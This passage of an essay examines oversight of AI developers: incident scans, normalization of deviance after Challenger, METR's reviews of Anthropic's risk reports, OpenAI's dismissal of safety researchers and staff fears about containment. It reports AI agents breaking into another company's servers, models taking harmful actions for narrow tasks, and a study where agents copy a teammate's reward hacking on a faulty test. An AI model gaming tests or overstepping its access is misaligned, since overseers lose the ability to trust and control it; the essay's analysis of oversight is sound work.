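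They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The review identified the same four incidents as serious, and no others. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a scan. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of how many the scan misses.

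### How an exception becomes the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a careful organisation can get used to signs of danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on an unusually cold morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven crew members died.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage these seals, though the design allowed for no damage. When they first found damage, after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin. Later flights caused more damage, some of it worse. Each safe return helped turn the latest exception into the standard for judging the next, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". In her account, people were following NASA's procedures for assessing risk, not secretly breaking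 rules, and those procedures allowed them to treat past success as evidence of safety.

The shuttle's 24 previous flights without losing a crew were poor evidence that it was safe, because at the usual 95% confidence, 24 successes can rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

An AI team that skips a review before a deadline and has no incident learns little about the risk of rare disasters, but it sets a precedent. Next time, whoever wants the review has to explain why this case is different. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. They couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

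Unlike people in an information cascade, those responsible for the seals could discuss the same damage reports, and they still drifted together.

### Telling drift from justified learning

A team that checks its AI tool's work less each year may be drifting, or it may have learned that the tool is reliable. One way to tell is to look at what the team relied on when it dropped each check. A team that has learned can point to a measured error rate for the model it uses now, from audits or planted faults, while a drifting team can point only to the absence of disaster. It also helps to know whether the team wrote down in advance which results would make it stop, and what it did when it got one. A team is also drifting if it rewrote that standard without learning anything new about the danger.

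Some of what Anthropic has published resembles drift. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Like the damaged seals, they were known anomalies before they contributed to something worse. The *Risk Report* also cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one of several reasons to think that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. This argument relies on an uneventful past, though the company acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

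Anthropic has also loosened some of its rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what competitors do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, because rules written before anyone knew much about a technology can be bad. But people who were gradually abandoning their commitments would probably give the same defence.

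Other evidence, however, suggests that Anthropic's staff were not simply getting used to anomalies. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". After the first search missed some transcripts, staff also examined more than 3,000 times as many.

To settle whether drift has occurred, a developer would have to show what it required before releasing each generation of models, when and why each requirement changed, and what share of planted faults its staff and monitors caught at the time. No AI developer seems to have published such a record, so drift at these companies is a reasonable worry but not an established finding.

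### METR's review of the risk report

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined the company's case that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

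If METR is right, the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, not because of the safeguards. Staff who take the low rating as evidence that the safeguards work are then mistaken. That mistake could have serious consequences if the next model is more capable and needs better safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak arguments more easily than missing facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions.

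Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to the criticisms, but it had announced closer access for METR five days before the review appeared. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis.

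### What an outsider can correct

METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but differed over why and how sure anyone could be. Differences like these can easily go unnoticed inside a company, because people who agree on a conclusion have little reason to compare their arguments for it. A new employee who hears from ten colleagues that the risk is low may not realise that they all got this from the same report. If an outsider publishes a separate assessment with reasons, she can compare it with what her colleagues told her. It is unknown whether the review changed anyone's mind at Anthropic.

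Outsiders can also dispute whether a result crosses a threshold that the company set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who have spent months on a model have reason to see an ambiguous result as just below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already argued that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

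The missing transcripts suggest that an outsider can help before giving any feedback. Anthropic's own staff found the gap because they had to assemble the transcripts for somebody else, much as many people have noticed a hole in their own argument while preparing to explain it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which no bank can do to its regulator. METR is competent to find a flaw but has no power to get it fixed, so it falls short of the effective challenge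 that American regulators ask of banks. Gyges is right that METR lacks this power, though the transcripts show that a reviewer without it can still be useful. There is also a risk that six people who spend every day among Anthropic's staff will gradually adopt the company's confidence.

Closer access has also made METR's work harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR did at least say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,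 so readers know the conclusions are uncertain.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on insiders who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI this autumn may have made some people less willing. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

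The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three said they feared that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

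An outsider can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both sides also have an interest in having their own account believed, and the researchers are describing the mood at a company where they no longer work.

No published survey covers what colleagues learned from the dismissals, so it can only be inferred. They could easily have inferred an injunctive norm, because dismissal is about the strongest sign of disapproval an employer can give. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that one of them connects this with talking to an outside evaluator. They may not know which document or message broke the rules. If so, a cautious employee would avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including conversations the company would welcome. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

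Even a small risk of losing their jobs could keep people quiet. Suppose an engineer's job is worth $500,000 a year to her and she thinks she has a 1% chance of losing it if she sends a frank email to an evaluator. Sending the email then costs her $5,000 on average for each year she would be out of work, and if it prevents an accident, most of the benefit goes to other people.

Colleagues could also have drawn the narrower, healthier lesson that they should take more care with confidential files. OpenAI could check by comparing how often staff contacted METR and raised concerns internally before and after September. If only file sharing fell, colleagues probably drew this narrower lesson, but if criticism fell too, the researchers' fear was probably justified.

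### Employees who doubt their own models

At least some staff still speak to reporters, though perhaps not openly. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The story draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expected to fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees thought executives did not grasp how severe the risks were.

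The story is good evidence against the idea that trust in AI has spread evenly through these companies, or that staff simply adopt their leaders' confidence. It is much weaker evidence of how common the doubts are, because "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The sources are anonymous, as is normal for leaks, so the story doesn't show whether they would say the same things in a meeting.

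People with such doubts may also rely on the models all day. The engineer in the payments team distrusted her coding tool and approved its work anyway. Similarly, a researcher can believe that a new model is unsafe to release and still accept code it wrote. The article doesn't say how closely the doubters check the models' work.

Some staff propose keeping the strongest models inside the company. That would protect the public from some dangers, but employees would still use the models to build and monitor other models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

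METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models in July to be low mainly because those models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Mills's sources say the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. That reason may therefore not apply to the unreleased models.

### AI agents that copy a teammate's cheating

AI agents may increasingly be among the colleagues who set an example in professional teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents, with no human participants. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 59 of 172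 agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a planted first cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so other agents may behave very differently. The results also aren't evidence about employees, who have reputations to protect and can ask a colleague why she approved something. They matter for mixed teams, though, because people and agents often work from the same record of accepted changes. If an engineer carelessly approves one bad change, a colleague or two might follow her example, but dozens of agents could copy it within hours. A newcomer who then found forty similar changes could reasonably take them for the team's standard. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate's warning if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it was marked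 as accepted, so in a team that includes such agents, the best time to object to a bad change is before anyone approves it.
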